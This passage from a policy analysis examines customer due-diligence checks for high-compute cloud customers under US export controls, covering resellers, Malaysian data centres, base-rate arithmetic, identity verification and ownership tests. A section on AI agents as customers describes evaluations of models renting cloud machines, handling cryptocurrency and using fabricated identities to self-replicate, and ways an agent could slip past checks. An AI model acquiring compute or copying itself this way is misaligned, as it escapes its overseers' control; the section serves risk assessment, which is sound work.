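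When a customer buys through a reseller, the information in the customer file described above is divided between two companies. The provider that owns the machines keeps the technical measurements, which show what the chips are doing. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition explained that the reseller may be the only one with the customer's contact and payment details, and that the machines' owner may have had no reason to collect them. Resellers also guard these details, because a supplier with a list of their customers could start selling to those customers directly.

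Colocation operators know even less, because the tenant owns the servers. The Business Times' *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* recounts a New York Times report that Speedmatrix operated Nvidia chips for Alibaba, the Chinese technology group, in a YTL Power data center in Johor, southern Malaysia. YTL said it was "completely untrue" that its data centers had helped transfer chips to Chinese customers, and described its service as space, power, cooling and connectivity. Speedmatrix's Singaporean parent, Megaspeed, has denied circumventing export controls. In November 2026 the United States put both companies on the Entity List.

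Whatever the truth about Alibaba, selling space and power wouldn't have shown YTL much about who was using the chips. Some of the corporate background was easier to find. Malaysian company filings named Megaspeed as Speedmatrix's parent, and The Business Times reports that an Alibaba subsidiary in Singapore had provided financing to Megaspeed, for which Speedmatrix pledged its IT equipment as collateral. A landlord checking whether its tenant could pay the rent might have come across that loan, but it would have had no commercial reason to object to a tenant with a wealthy backer.

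### Missing, unverified and unshared facts

The provider probably doesn't know the Canadian start-up's beneficial owners, which drug companies are paying for its models, or how many chips it rents elsewhere. The provider could learn some of this by asking before it signs the contract. Asking later may mean renegotiating, as SIIA warned in its comments on the 2024 proposal. Details of how a customer trains its models would be harder to get at any stage, because customers treat them as trade secrets.

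Other facts are on file but unverified. The start-up told a salesperson on the first call that it works for drug companies, and the provider has never checked this with any of them. Asking the same question on an official form would change little if the provider still took the answer on trust. Voci argued that the whole 2024 proposal depended on malicious actors "providing truthful information" about who and where they were. The proposal did require providers to verify foreign customers' identities, so his objection applies better to a statement of purpose, which no public registry can confirm. Chip-hours need much less checking because the provider meters them itself.

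A provider can hold reliable facts that no government has. Lawfare observed in 2024 that the proposed rules could give the Biden administration "a unique view" of who was training advanced AI on American clouds. The cloud companies already knew who their largest AI customers were, but the government didn't have the full list, and without a final rule it still has no routine way to get it. Providers may also need a legal basis to hand over customer records, and SIIA argued that the Stored Communications Act would have been an obstacle to the 2024 proposal.

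Malaysia's government was in this position in November 2026. The country has 117 approved data center projects, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*, and the remote-access rule had just made it important to know which of them served Chinese companies. But the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said his ministry did not yet have details from operators about their China-based customers, The Jakarta Post reports. Royce Tan, an analyst at MBSB Research, found this understandable because no one had previously required operators to disclose such information and most had signed confidentiality agreements with their clients.

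Malaysia has been tracking AI chips rather than the people who use them. Since July 2025 it has required permits to export or re-export advanced American AI chips. *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026) reports that a planned law would record the operators and locations of new data centers and the number of chips they bring in. When reporters asked about tenants breaking US rules, Johari wanted to see the shipping manifests before accusing anyone. A manifest can help show that chips left the country, but a company in China that uses chips in Johor remotely ships nothing. Any evidence of that use would be in the server operator's records.

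The ministry now intends to collect customer information as well, but only where the chips fall under US export controls. The Digital Ministry doesn't expect to present its data center bill to Parliament until 2027. In the meantime, BIS can ask chip suppliers for the data centers' customer checks, so the US government may learn who rents computing power in Johor before the Malaysian government does.

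Neither government can get information from an operator that the operator never had. A duty to report customers would have required YTL to name Speedmatrix, but YTL might not have been able to name anyone Speedmatrix was working for.

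## How to judge whether a check adds information

A check adds information if it gives its recipient a fact they didn't already have and could act on. Providers' files on their largest customers are missing some facts and contain others that are unverified or never reach the government. A new check could address any of these gaps, or it could just repeat what the sales team already collected. To judge a check, it helps to ask who would learn something new from it, whether anyone has verified the information, how hard it would be to fake, and whether it could change a decision.

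### The four questions

A provider learns nothing from reporting chip-hours it has already billed, but BIS may learn a great deal. A check can also produce names the government already has. Starting in 2016, the US Treasury required title insurers in certain counties to report the true owners of companies that bought expensive homes without a mortgage. Collin, Hollenbach and Szakonyi (2022) report in *The impact of beneficial ownership transparency on illicit purchases of U.S. property* that 37 percent of the 23,659 reports filed by August 2019 involved someone who had already appeared in a suspicious activity report, a bank's confidential report of suspected crime. The Treasury already had those names, but it may not have known about the home purchases.

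A complete form can still be wrong, so it matters whether anyone has verified the information. Britain requires foreign companies that own property there to name their owners in a public register. *The End of Londongrad* (Collin, Hollenbach and Szakonyi, 2025) found that 73 percent of companies based in tax havens listed a person as owner, compared with 66 percent of the others, which made the haven companies seem more open. The researchers then removed people with tax haven addresses, whom they suspected of standing in for someone else, and the havens' share fell to 44 percent. Allowing for trust and nominee companies lowered it to 42 percent, while the share for the other companies barely moved. The researchers had grounds for suspicion but no proof. Even so, counting completed forms would not have revealed the problem.

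BIS's rule on chip exports to China, in the Federal Register (2026), requires both asserted and verified evidence. The recipient promises to screen its remote users, and an independent laboratory reviews every shipment before it leaves the United States. The laboratory's findings don't depend on the recipient's honesty, but they cover only the chips, not who will use them.

Verification doesn't help much if a customer can easily arrange for a misleading claim to be true. A front company set up last month will pass a registry search because it really exists. It would have more trouble producing five years of audited accounts and a list of paying clients who answer the phone.

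A fact can also be new, verified and hard to fake without changing what anyone does. Under the remote-access rule, for example, discovering that a customer has a Chinese parent company can hold up a chip shipment to a data center in Norway but not to one in Virginia. A refusal to answer can also hold up the shipment to Norway, because the rule treats it as a red flag.

### Counting true and false flags

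Even a good check makes mistakes, and they matter more when the problem it is meant to detect is rare. In an invented example, 4 of 400 high-compute customers conceal an ultimate parent in a restricted country. The base rate, meaning how common the problem is before anyone runs the check, is therefore 1 percent.

The check flags 80 percent of concealers and 5 percent of honest customers, so a concealer is 16 times as likely as an honest customer to be flagged. This is the check's likelihood ratio. On average, it will flag 3.2 of the 4 concealers and 19.8 of the 396 honest customers, so about 14 percent of the 23 flagged customers will be concealers.

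*The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) gives the general rule:

odds after a flag = likelihood ratio × odds before it

The odds before the check are 4 to 396, or 1 to 99. Multiplying by 16 gives odds of 16 to 99, which is again a probability of about 14 percent. The usual mistake, known as the prosecutor's fallacy, is to assume that because the check flags only 5 percent of honest customers, only 5 percent of flagged customers are honest. The actual share is 86 percent.

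*The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (Pollanen, 2026) calculates how accurate a flag must be to be useful, for the tools that American courts use to predict which defendants will commit violent crimes before trial. At a base rate of 1 percent, a flag needs a likelihood ratio of 33 to be right a quarter of the time and 99 to be right half the time. A check that catches 80 percent of concealers would reach 99 only if it flagged about 3 of the 396 honest customers. The court tools seem to have ratios of 2 to 6, so the 16 in the example may be too high. However, a customer's ownership is an existing fact that someone can investigate, whereas the courts are trying to predict the future.

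A flag that is right 14 percent of the time would be a very poor reason to refuse service, because the provider would turn away about six honest customers for every concealer. It could still be a good reason to ask more questions. At the banks' highest estimate of $4,500 per customer review, reviewing all 23 flagged customers would cost about $100,000, which is little compared with the contracts involved.

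The small number of customers makes false alarms easier to handle, because a provider's compliance staff can look into 20 customers properly. Software that detects computer intrusions has to screen far more events. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) recounts that Stefan Axelsson raised the base-rate problem for this software in 2000, and that most such systems still have false-alarm rates of around 1 in 100. On a network with a million harmless events a day, that rate would produce 10,000 false alarms daily.

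### When contracting has already found most of them

Now suppose that ordinary contracting has already exposed 3 of the 4 concealers, perhaps because a parent company had to guarantee the payments or the credit team asked who was behind a large deposit. That leaves one concealer and the 396 honest customers. Among them, the new check adds at most 0.8 expected detections and still produces 19.8 false flags, so only about 4 percent of its flags on these customers are correct.

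A compliance report could greatly overstate what the check added. The check would flag, on average, 2.4 of the 3 concealers that the provider already knew about, and a report that counted them would list 3.2 detections. Measuring what the check added requires a record of what the provider knew beforehand.

Even 0.8 is probably too high. The remaining concealer got past the lawyers and the credit team, so it is likely to be better disguised than the other three. If the check relies on the same registration papers and bank references used in contracting, it may flag this company no more often than an honest one. The likelihood ratio would then be 1, and a flag would add no information.

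Fresh evidence has the opposite effect. In the original example, with 4 concealers and 23 flags, the provider could run a second check with the same error rates on the flagged customers. If the two checks make their mistakes independently, the second will flag about 2.6 concealers and 1 honest customer, so about 72 percent of its flags will be right. However, it will miss some concealers that the first check caught. Independence is a strong assumption, but it is more plausible when the provider searches a registry and then looks at where users log in than when it reads the same documents twice.

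Providers can't get this improvement by rescoring the evidence they have. Pollanen proves that rescaling a risk score doesn't change the likelihood ratio at any cutoff if people stay ranked in the same order. For example, a provider learns nothing new about a customer by replacing "elevated risk" with a score of 83 out of 100.

Pollanen also shows, in a simplified model, that risk markers work less well in groups where innocent people often have them. If the markers include Chinese investors or links to Chinese universities, a check will flag a larger share of honest Singaporean companies than of honest Canadian ones. A flag on a Singaporean company would then be weaker evidence, unless concealers were also more common in Singapore.

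### Deterrence, accountability and records

A defender of customer checks could object that counting detections misses much of their purpose, because checks can be useful without catching anyone at sign-up. A company with a hidden parent may never apply if it expects questions about its owners. If it applies and lies in writing, prosecutors can use the lie against it. Records of who signed the contract and when the chips were switched on can also help investigators who receive a tip two years later. Egan and Heim wanted providers to keep records partly to help investigations and partly so that providers could show they had complied.

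The objection is right about deterrence, and the arithmetic strengthens it. If the check deters 3 of the 4 concealers from applying, the remaining applicants are one concealer and 396 honest customers, and about 4 percent of the check's flags are right. That is the same figure as when contracting had made the check largely redundant. A low hit rate therefore can't distinguish a useless check from one that has deterred most concealers. To tell which it is, researchers have to look at whether people behave differently once the check exists.

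Collin, Hollenbach and Szakonyi did this for both property programs, with opposite results. In the United States, they compared home sales from 2014 to 2019 in counties covered by the Treasury's orders with sales in counties not covered, or not yet covered. They found no lasting fall in cash purchases by companies. Buyers didn't cluster just below the price that triggered a report, as New York buyers do to avoid the state's "mansion tax". Collin and colleagues blame weak checking and enforcement. After three years the Treasury had reviewed compliance at only one of 29 title companies, and in 2020 officials knew of no property seized because of the reports.

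In Britain, property purchases by companies in tax havens fell relative to purchases by other foreign companies after the government announced the register in 2022. Existing owners mostly kept their properties. Collin and colleagues put the fall in purchases at roughly £255 million a month, or about £25 million without the five biggest havens. Sanctions on Russia probably explain part of it, but most of the estimates stayed similar in size when the researchers excluded the havens that Russians favor.

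The researchers think the British register worked better because journalists and campaigners could search it, though they couldn't test this directly. Britain also had a simple sanction: a foreign company that didn't register couldn't get legal title to a new property. Checks on cloud customers would probably keep the answers confidential, like the American program, but a provider could withhold the service, much as Britain could withhold title. Both studies are working papers about houses, so they are better evidence that enforcement matters than of how many compute customers a check would deter.

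The American reports had some value as records. Six law enforcement agencies and two task forces told government auditors that they had used the reports in investigations. But the Treasury took more than two years to start systematically contacting agencies to share them, so many must have sat unused.

The companies that do the checking can also be held legally accountable. National Law Review explains that the records chip suppliers keep under the remote-access rule help an honest supplier show it had no "knowledge" of a prohibited use. A missing record can count against a careless supplier. BIS benefits from this accountability even if no customer check ever exposes a Chinese parent company.

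These benefits are real, but they should be counted separately from detection because they don't all come from the same part of a check. A provider can keep a good audit trail without flagging any customers. A signed statement with a penalty for lying may deter as many dishonest customers as a 40-page questionnaire. Anyone who defends the questionnaire as a deterrent should therefore explain how its extra questions add to deterrence.

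The benefits also depend on the government enforcing penalties. Otherwise, a customer with something to hide has little reason to fear making a false statement, and even an investigator's best records have no consequences. A former employee or a foreign intelligence service might expose the customer even if the check doesn't, but someone still has to act on the discovery.

### When the base rate is unknown

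A more basic objection is that nobody knows how many high-compute customers conceal a restricted parent. The 4 in 400 figure is made up, and the result depends heavily on it. The table keeps the check's 80 percent and 5 percent rates and changes only the number of concealers.

| Concealers among 400 customers | Expected true flags | Expected false flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
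| 0 | 0 | 20.0 | 0% |
| 1 | 0.8 | 20.0 | 4% |
| 4 | 3.2 | 19.8 | 14% |
| 24 | 19.2 | 18.8 | 51% |
| 40 | 32.0 | 18.0 | 64% |

This objection clearly rules out relying on the 14 percent figure or claiming with confidence that the check is worth its cost. The check would be very valuable if 40 customers were concealing their real owners. The error rates are also guesses, since nobody appears to have tested such checks on cloud customers whose real owners were already known.

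Other conclusions hold in every row, whatever the base rate. The number of false flags stays between 18 and 20, so a provider knows roughly how many honest customers it will investigate, even though total reviews rise with the number of concealers. If two checks catch the same concealers, the one that flags fewer honest customers is better. A check that consists only of rereading the papers from contracting adds almost no information, whether there are 4 concealers or 40.

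Aiming a check at customers who are more likely to be hiding something also helps, and is the reason for having enhanced due diligence. Suppose 40 of the 400 customers are newly formed companies with no obvious source of income, and 3 of the 4 concealers are among them. Checking only those 40 would catch 2.4 concealers on average, with fewer than 2 false flags. This works only if the provider is right about which customers are more likely to be concealers, and a concealer that learned the rule could buy an older company to avoid the check.

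Providers could try to measure the base rate of concealment by investigating a random sample of customers, including those who had passed every check, but rare concealment would still be hard to measure. If investigators examined 40 of the 400 customers and made no mistakes, finding no concealers would be fairly strong evidence that there were fewer than 30. But if there were 4, the sample would miss all of them about two-thirds of the time.

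## Verified identity

The most basic check on a high-compute customer establishes that the company renting the chips legally exists, that the provider is dealing with that company and not an impostor, and that whoever signs the contract has the power to bind it. A provider can confirm in minutes that a company exists by searching a public register, but an impostor can use the same register to find a suitable company to impersonate.

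A secure login proves only that a person holds the password or security key for an account, not who that person is. If the provider never found out who opened the account, a strong login system just protects an unknown customer's account from intruders.

Sanctions screening checks only the name the customer gives, so a false name will pass. eCFR's *Customer identification program requirements for banks*, the online text of the US rule, treats screening as a separate step from verifying identity. In Europe, AMLA's *Consultation Paper on Draft RTS under Article 28(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1624* (2026), a draft standard from the EU's new Anti-Money Laundering Authority, covers financial sanctions but not arms embargoes or trade restrictions. A cloud provider that copied the European bank rules would have to add the Entity List and other export-control lists itself.

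Nor does a verified identity show who owns the company. A shell company can have entirely genuine papers.

### How a provider would do it

Suppose the Canadian start-up from the earlier example, with its $70 million order for 4,000 H100s, applies to a provider that follows European bank practice. Under Article 22 of the EU's anti-money-laundering regulation, which will apply from July 2027, the start-up would give its legal form and name, country of creation, registered address, main place of business if that is elsewhere, and the names of its legal representatives. It would also give its registration number, tax number and Legal Entity Identifier (a 20-character code that identifies one company worldwide, used mainly in financial markets) if it has them. These numbers are more useful than the name, because companies change their names and two companies in different countries can share one.

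The provider then needs evidence that doesn't depend on the start-up's word. AMLA's draft accepts documents such as certificates of incorporation, audited accounts, articles of association and official copies from a public register. Ordering the copy directly from the register is safest, since a customer can edit a PDF. Even a genuine copy proves only what somebody filed. Britain's Companies House, for example, didn't require new directors to verify their identities until November 2025. AMLA expects banks to assess how reliable each source is and lets them reuse the assessment, so a provider would have to assess the Canadian register only once.

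The provider would also need to check the signatory. If the register lists her as a director, the extract may show that she can bind the company, although some companies require two signatures. If she is the head of infrastructure, the provider would want a power of attorney or board resolution that covers a contract of this size. It would also ask for her passport or an official electronic identity, to confirm that she is the person named in the papers. The US rule (eCFR) is looser than the European draft on this point. It requires banks to look into the people with authority over a company's account only in some riskier cases, when they can't verify the company in any other way.

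Banks can also use methods that don't involve documents. They may contact the customer, compare its answers with a public database, ask other financial institutions for references or obtain a financial statement. A phone call can be the most valuable of these, provided that the bank finds the number independently, because a number taken from the applicant's email will reach the applicant whether or not the applicant is honest.

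Sometimes the sources conflict. The register might show the start-up's old address because the company moved last month, or a director might say on the phone that she has never heard of the order. The old address needs a correction and a note in the file, but the director's denial should stop the sale until someone explains it. The EU regulation similarly lets a bank ask the customer to resolve spelling differences and outdated entries in owners' details instead of reporting them, unless the customer is high-risk.

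US banks must record how they resolved any substantive discrepancy. They must also have procedures for refusing an account, limiting its use while checks continue, closing it, and reporting the customer to the authorities. A cloud provider could similarly let the start-up test its software on eight chips while the lawyers wait for a missing power of attorney. The FDIC, a US bank regulator, requires banks to verify enough to form a "reasonable belief" that they know who the customer is, so a provider following the same standard wouldn't need to confirm every detail.

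American banks can finish verifying a customer's identity within a reasonable time after opening the account, while the EU regulation normally requires verification before the relationship begins. Verifying first suits computing better, because a bank that discovers an impostor may still be holding some of the money, but a provider can't take back chip-hours that the customer has already used.

### Forged papers and faked faces

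Most of the identity check can happen remotely, but AI has made remote checks easier to fool. Under AMLA's draft, a bank verifying someone remotely must use official electronic identities where it can. Otherwise, it may use a system that compares the person with the photograph in their identity document. The bank must stop the process if there is any doubt about the person's identity, and must keep the images and data so that someone can re-examine them later.

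These are sensible precautions, but it is hard to find good public data on how many forged company documents or faked faces get past them. Firms that sell fraud detection report steep rises in deepfakes (AI-generated images, video or voices of people). However, these firms have a financial interest in the problem, and counts of detected attempts don't measure how many succeeded.

The evidence is strong enough to take the threat of AI-generated fakes seriously. In November 2024 the US Treasury warned that criminals were using AI-generated identity documents to get around banks' identity checks. Earlier that year, a finance employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong sent fraudsters about $25 million after a video call with deepfakes of colleagues. The Arup case was a payment fraud rather than a failed check on a new customer, but it shows that a live video call is weak proof of identity.

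For a $70 million contract, a provider that takes ordinary care can avoid most of this by ordering the register extract itself, calling the company back on a number it found independently, and sending someone to the customer's office, since the airfare is trivial at that price. Only the register search works for a website with 100,000 sign-ups, where software makes the decisions and the provider never meets anyone.

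### Three companies, real and misused

A listed AI company is the easiest customer to verify. Its accounts, directors and address are public, so a registry search adds almost nothing. Checking that the signatory may act for the company is worthwhile, but the lawyers would do it anyway. AMAFI, a French association of financial-market firms, similarly says that investment firms verify who may act for a professional client mainly to protect themselves against legal risk and fraud. In its draft, AMLA tells banks to consider the information they already hold before asking for it again, and a cloud provider could do the same.

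Formal identity verification might still help a government. The contract may be with one of the company's many subsidiaries, and a registration number or legal entity identifier (LEI) would let officials match that contract with the subsidiary's contracts elsewhere.

A two-month-old subsidiary that offers to pay $70 million in advance will also pass if its papers are real. It may not have a tax number yet, but a US bank could still open an account after confirming that the company had applied for one. None of this is suspicious in itself, since large groups often set up a new company for a project or a country. If the subsidiary claims to belong to a well-known group, the provider can call the group's head office to check, which would expose a false claim. If it claims no such connection, the provider has verified the identity of a company with no track record, and still has to find out who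 owns it and where the money came from.

Suppose a thief steals the administrator's password at a genuine drug company that has been a customer for six years, then starts 800 chips over a weekend at a cost of about $77,000. The provider's identity file is accurate but doesn't help, because somebody else is using the account. The right defense is a stronger login, such as a physical security key. Another identity check would help only if the unusual order prompted the provider to call a contact it already knew before releasing the chips. That call would also be the best chance of catching a thief who opened a new account with copies of the company's genuine papers.

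### AI agents as customers

A harder case is an AI agent (a model that takes actions on its own) that opens an account and pays with money it controls. Egan and Heim raised this possibility in a 2023 footnote, imagining a model that behaved like a computer worm and sought more compute, perhaps to copy itself. They wanted measures to ensure that anything accessing compute was a legitimate legal entity.

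An AI agent is not a legal person, so it couldn't pass an identity check honestly. It would have to invent a person or company, take over someone else's account, or get a human to help.

*RepliBench* (2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced AI models, measures skills an AI would need to copy itself across the internet. The Institute gave seven leading models 20 kinds of task in a closed environment, with simulated services where possible. The models were good at navigating cloud providers' websites, renting suitable machines and handling cryptocurrency, but they failed completely when they had to pass a simple identity check with a fabricated identity. The Institute concluded that models would face significant barriers to using the traditional financial system without human help. It expected their performance on identity checks to improve substantially,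 because better image generators had come out since the tests.

The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) later tracked 11 of the 20 evaluations but gives no separate figure for the identity check. Across those 11, the best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5 percent of the time, while by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60 percent of the time. Models did best at obtaining compute and money, and worse at installing copies of themselves and keeping them running.

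All these tasks are simplified, and the AI Security Institute's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* notes that even a perfect score wouldn't necessarily mean a model could copy itself in the real world. But models have improved a great deal since summer 2025, so it would be unwise to rely on the 2025 failures as evidence that an identity check will stop a current model, especially a check that only involves uploading pictures to a website.

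An identity check also can't stop an agent that rents too little compute to trigger it. Running a copy of a model may take only one server or a few. At the assumed $2 per chip-hour, a server with eight H100s costs $384 a day, so the agent would be far below the high-compute tier and would not face enhanced due diligence. The check would matter if the agent had enough money to rent hundreds of chips. Requiring a registered company, a human signatory and an office visit would then be a much more serious obstacle than a web form.

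The agent could pay someone to register a company and sign the contract. The provider would then verify a real company and a real person without discovering the agent. But the provider would have the name of a human who had accepted legal responsibility and whom investigators could question.

Many agents that order compute will do so for the ordinary reason that a company has let its software rent more machines when it needs them. The company is then the customer, and the agent is like an employee with a purchasing card. The provider could record which officer gave the agent access and how much it may spend.

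### Large contracts and self-service accounts

Skeptics can argue that identity verification adds least at the top tier, where providers know their customers before signing a contract. This is mostly true of nine-figure contracts, since the provider's file already holds most of what a formal check would collect.

But the remote-access rule applies to much smaller deals. At $2 per chip-hour, $100 million rents about 5,700 H100s for a year, while the 758 needed to cross the rule's threshold would cost about $13 million for a year or $255,000 for a week. A small neocloud with idle chips might well sell a week of access to a company it had just met, particularly if the company paid in advance.

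Heim and colleagues thought that identity verification was probably feasible for large-scale customers if the process was rigorous enough. A well-funded customer who was actively hiding its identity might call for further checks, such as commissioning an intelligence report on the company, as banks sometimes do. Such a report would be a waste of money for a publicly listed AI company, but reasonable for an unknown company that wants 758 chips at short notice.

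Self-service accounts need a different approach. Cloud companies typically limit how many AI chips a new account can start, and the customer has to request more. That request is a good time to verify identity, because a student who rents one chip for an afternoon wouldn't have to go through the check.

A customer could get around this by opening 20 accounts and renting 40 chips on each, for 800 in total. Chips scattered like this could still run many copies of a finished model. If the provider has verified only email addresses, it may see 20 unrelated small customers. If each account had a verified company registration number, the provider could recognize them as one customer, unless the customer had set up 20 companies. Looking up a registration number with software costs far less than a full review by a bank, though an individual who rents chips doesn't have a number to look up. And if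 the 20 accounts are with 20 different providers, the number helps only if someone compares the providers' records.

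## Ownership and control

Once a provider knows that a company exists, an ownership check establishes who holds the company's shares, who can give orders to its managers, and whether the provider may serve those people. A listed AI company's annual report contains most of this information, but the provider would probably be learning it for the first time about the Canadian start-up with the $70 million order.

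"Ownership" has several legal meanings, however, and a customer can count as Chinese-owned under one American rule but not under another.

### What counts as an owner

FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, from the manual for US bank examiners, describes a two-part test for identifying the individuals who own or control a company. Under the ownership part, a bank must identify every individual who directly or indirectly owns 25 percent or more of the company's equity. A company can have at most four such owners and may have none. Under the control part, the bank must always name one individual with "significant responsibility to control, manage or direct" the company, such as the chief executive. If a customer belongs to a large corporation with 100,000 small shareholders, the bank may record only the customer's own chief executive.

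The Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), which wrote this rule, has been reducing the paperwork but has kept the 25 percent test. Banks must verify the owners' identities, but since February 2026 they have not had to do so again each time the same company opens another account, according to FinCEN's *CDD Rule Consolidated FAQs* (2026). WilmerHale's *FinCEN Proposes Revisions to Beneficial Owner Information Collection* (2026) reports that a proposal of 17 November would make this relief permanent, and that the other two changes concern owners' immigration status and tax numbers. WilmerHale sees little value in collecting the same information repeatedly. The same would apply to a cloud customer that orders a second cluster a month after the first, provided that its owners haven't changed.

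The term "substantial control" comes from a different FinCEN rule, which required companies to report their owners to the government. Egan and Heim adopted this definition for compute. The definition keeps the 25 percent test but widens the control test to cover every senior officer, anyone who can appoint or remove those officers or most of the board, and anyone with substantial influence over important decisions. A shareholder with 10 percent and a contractual right to choose three of the five directors would count, but a bank applying its own rule could miss that person.

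Sanctions law uses a higher ownership threshold but considers owners that are companies as well as people. The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) treats a company as sanctioned if sanctioned parties together own 50 percent or more of it, even if the company itself is not on a sanctions list. Two sanctioned shareholders with 30 percent each would meet the threshold. A sanctioned person who runs a company but owns only 49 percent of it doesn't trigger the rule, though OFAC advises caution in such cases.

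BIS copied the 50 percent test in September 2025 with its "affiliates rule," which extends the export restrictions on a listed company to any foreign company in which it owns 50 percent or more. Holland & Knight's *BIS Expands Impact Of U.S. Export Controls With 50 Percent Rule* (2025) explains that the owner must itself be on the Entity List, the Military End-User List or part of the sanctions list. A Chinese company that is on none of these lists can own all of a customer without triggering the rule.

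The affiliates rule was in force for about six weeks before BIS suspended it in November 2025. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extends the suspension until 10 January 2027. BIS gave no substantive reason, but Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) links it to the US-China trade truce, in which China suspended its own restrictions on rare-earth exports.

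Under the suspended rule, an exporter also had to treat significant minority ownership by a listed company, or shared directors, as a red flag and resolve it before shipping, according to Mondaq's *Department Of Commerce Publishes Interim Final Rule Implementing 'Affiliate' Rule* (2025). Crowell & Moring maintains that this duty applies despite the suspension. That seems to conflict with BIS's notice, which also suspends the changes to part 732 of the regulations, which contains the list of red flags. A cautious exporter would ask about such links anyway, since the rule could return in January.

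The remote-access rule uses two more tests. The test for the license requirement is where the customer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters, with no percentage threshold. (National Law Review mentions a "50 percent test" in connection with an older BIS rule, but that test appears to concern who uses a data center, not who owns its customers.) The customer checks use a broader test, "any direct or indirect ownership or control" by persons in a restricted country, as quoted in Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026).

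If "any" is read literally, it includes a single share. Nearly every large listed company would answer yes, because someone in China probably owns some of its stock. Unless BIS sets a minimum stake, data centers will presumably choose their own.

### One chain, two percentages

Suppose a founder in Shenzhen owns all of a Chinese company. The Chinese company owns 60 percent of a holding company in Singapore, which owns 40 percent of a customer in Norway. How much of the customer does the Chinese company own?

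One answer is to multiply 60 percent by 40 percent, which gives 24 percent. This is the Chinese company's share of the customer's dividends. If the customer pays out $10 million, $4 million goes to the holding company, and the Chinese company is entitled to $2.4 million of that.

Measured by votes instead, the Chinese company's share of the customer is 40 percent. Its majority in the holding company normally lets it decide how the holding company votes all its shares in the customer. The minority shareholders in Singapore get part of the dividends but can't direct any of the votes. A 40 percent share may be enough to run the customer. If the shareholders at a meeting hold only 75 percent of all votes, the holding company has 53 percent of the votes present.

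| Test | Does it catch the chain? |
|---|---|
| 25 percent ownership, multiplied | No: the founder's stake is 24 percent |
| 25 percent ownership, with control attributed upward | Yes: the stake is 40 percent |
| Control part of the bank rule | Probably not: the customer's chief executive satisfies it |
| Substantial control | Yes, if the founder can choose the board or sway important decisions |
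| 50 percent, for sanctions or the affiliates rule | No: 40 percent is too little, even if the Chinese company is on a list |
| Ultimate parent in a restricted country | Depends on who owns the other 60 percent |
| Any direct or indirect ownership or control | Yes |

When a sanctioned party owns at least half of a holding company, OFAC attributes the holding company's whole stake in a customer to that party. Winston & Strawn's *The BIS 50 Percent Ownership Rule* (2025) confirms that the affiliates rule counts ownership the same way. Suppose the Chinese company were on the relevant list and owned 60 percent of a holding company that owned 40 percent of the customer. If it bought another 10 percent of the customer directly, its stake would count as 50 percent and the rule would apply. Multiplying the 60 and 40 percent stakes before adding the direct 10 percent would give only 34 percent.

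To apply the 25 percent test, American banks commonly multiply the ownership percentages along the chain. The EU's anti-money-laundering regulation uses the same calculation, but also counts anyone who controls a company that holds at least 25 percent of the customer. The founder would be a beneficial owner under that rule, which seems the better result for computing, where who gets to use the chips matters more than who receives the dividends.

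To apply the ultimate-parent test, a provider needs a full list of the customer's shareholders. If a Chinese company owns 40 percent of the customer and one Norwegian family owns the rest, the parent is Norwegian and the Chinese company is a large minority investor. If the other 60 percent is split among 500 employees and small investors, the Chinese company may well be the parent in practice. A provider that asks only about shareholders from restricted countries can't tell these cases apart.

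An investor who knows the ownership threshold can stay below it. The investor loses very little by going from 26 percent to 24 percent, and the customer will behave as it did before. Some honest investors also stop at 24 percent to avoid the paperwork.

### A lender with no shares

Now suppose the Norwegian customer is a small cloud company that rents some chips and owns other servers. Instead of holding shares in the holding company, the Chinese company sells them and lends the customer $20 million, secured by the servers the customer owns. The Chinese company then has no stake, so every shareholding test gives the same result as for a customer with no Chinese connection.

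The lender may have as much influence as before. Loan contracts often require the lender's consent before the borrower takes on more debt, sells major assets or changes hands. If the customer stops paying, the lender can take the servers. It could also accept computing time in place of interest.

The substantial-control test comes closest to covering this because it includes control through financing arrangements. But it exempts creditors whose rights only protect repayment. An ordinary secured loan would therefore be exempt, while a loan that let the Chinese company choose the customer's managers probably wouldn't be. The remote-access rule's phrase "ownership or control" could also cover the second loan if the provider knew about it.

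Secured loans are often easy to find because lenders in many countries register their security publicly to stop other creditors from claiming the servers first. The entry is unusually good evidence, since the lender files it to protect its own money and it does not rely on the customer's honesty. An unsecured loan or a large advance payment leaves no such entry, so the provider would have to ask for the customer's accounts.

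Borrowing against chips isn't suspicious in itself. In 2023 CoreWeave raised $2.3 billion in debt with Nvidia chips as collateral. If most honest cloud companies have secured loans, knowing that a customer has one barely helps a provider tell whether that customer is a front. The provider needs to know who the lender is and what the contract allows the lender to do.

### Megaspeed, Speedmatrix and Apex

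Megaspeed, the Singaporean cloud company whose Malaysian unit rented space from YTL, is the best-documented case of this kind. *The New York Times* reported in October 2025 that Megaspeed had split off from 7Road, a Chinese gaming company, in 2023. It then bought very large numbers of Nvidia chips. Speedmatrix, the Malaysian unit, received more than 200 shipments of Nvidia technology between June 2024 and June 2025, according to trade records cited by the newspaper. The US restricts the export of this technology to China, but receiving it in Malaysia wasn't in itself illegal.

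The link to Alibaba is on the public record. The Straits Times' *Alibaba-Megaspeed financing link traced via S'pore, Malaysia units amid Nvidia chip scrutiny* (2026) found that, under an agreement dated 18 June 2024, Speedmatrix had pledged IT and network equipment, intellectual property and related rights to Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singaporean company. Apex could claim these assets if Speedmatrix failed to meet certain contractual obligations. Malaysian records showed that the arrangement was still active on 11 November 2026.

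Singapore's company records traced Apex's ownership to an immediate parent in the Cayman Islands, and from there to Alibaba Group Holding. Apex's accounts described its business as "providing procurement activities". One of its directors has also been a director of Alibaba Cloud's Singaporean company since 2016.

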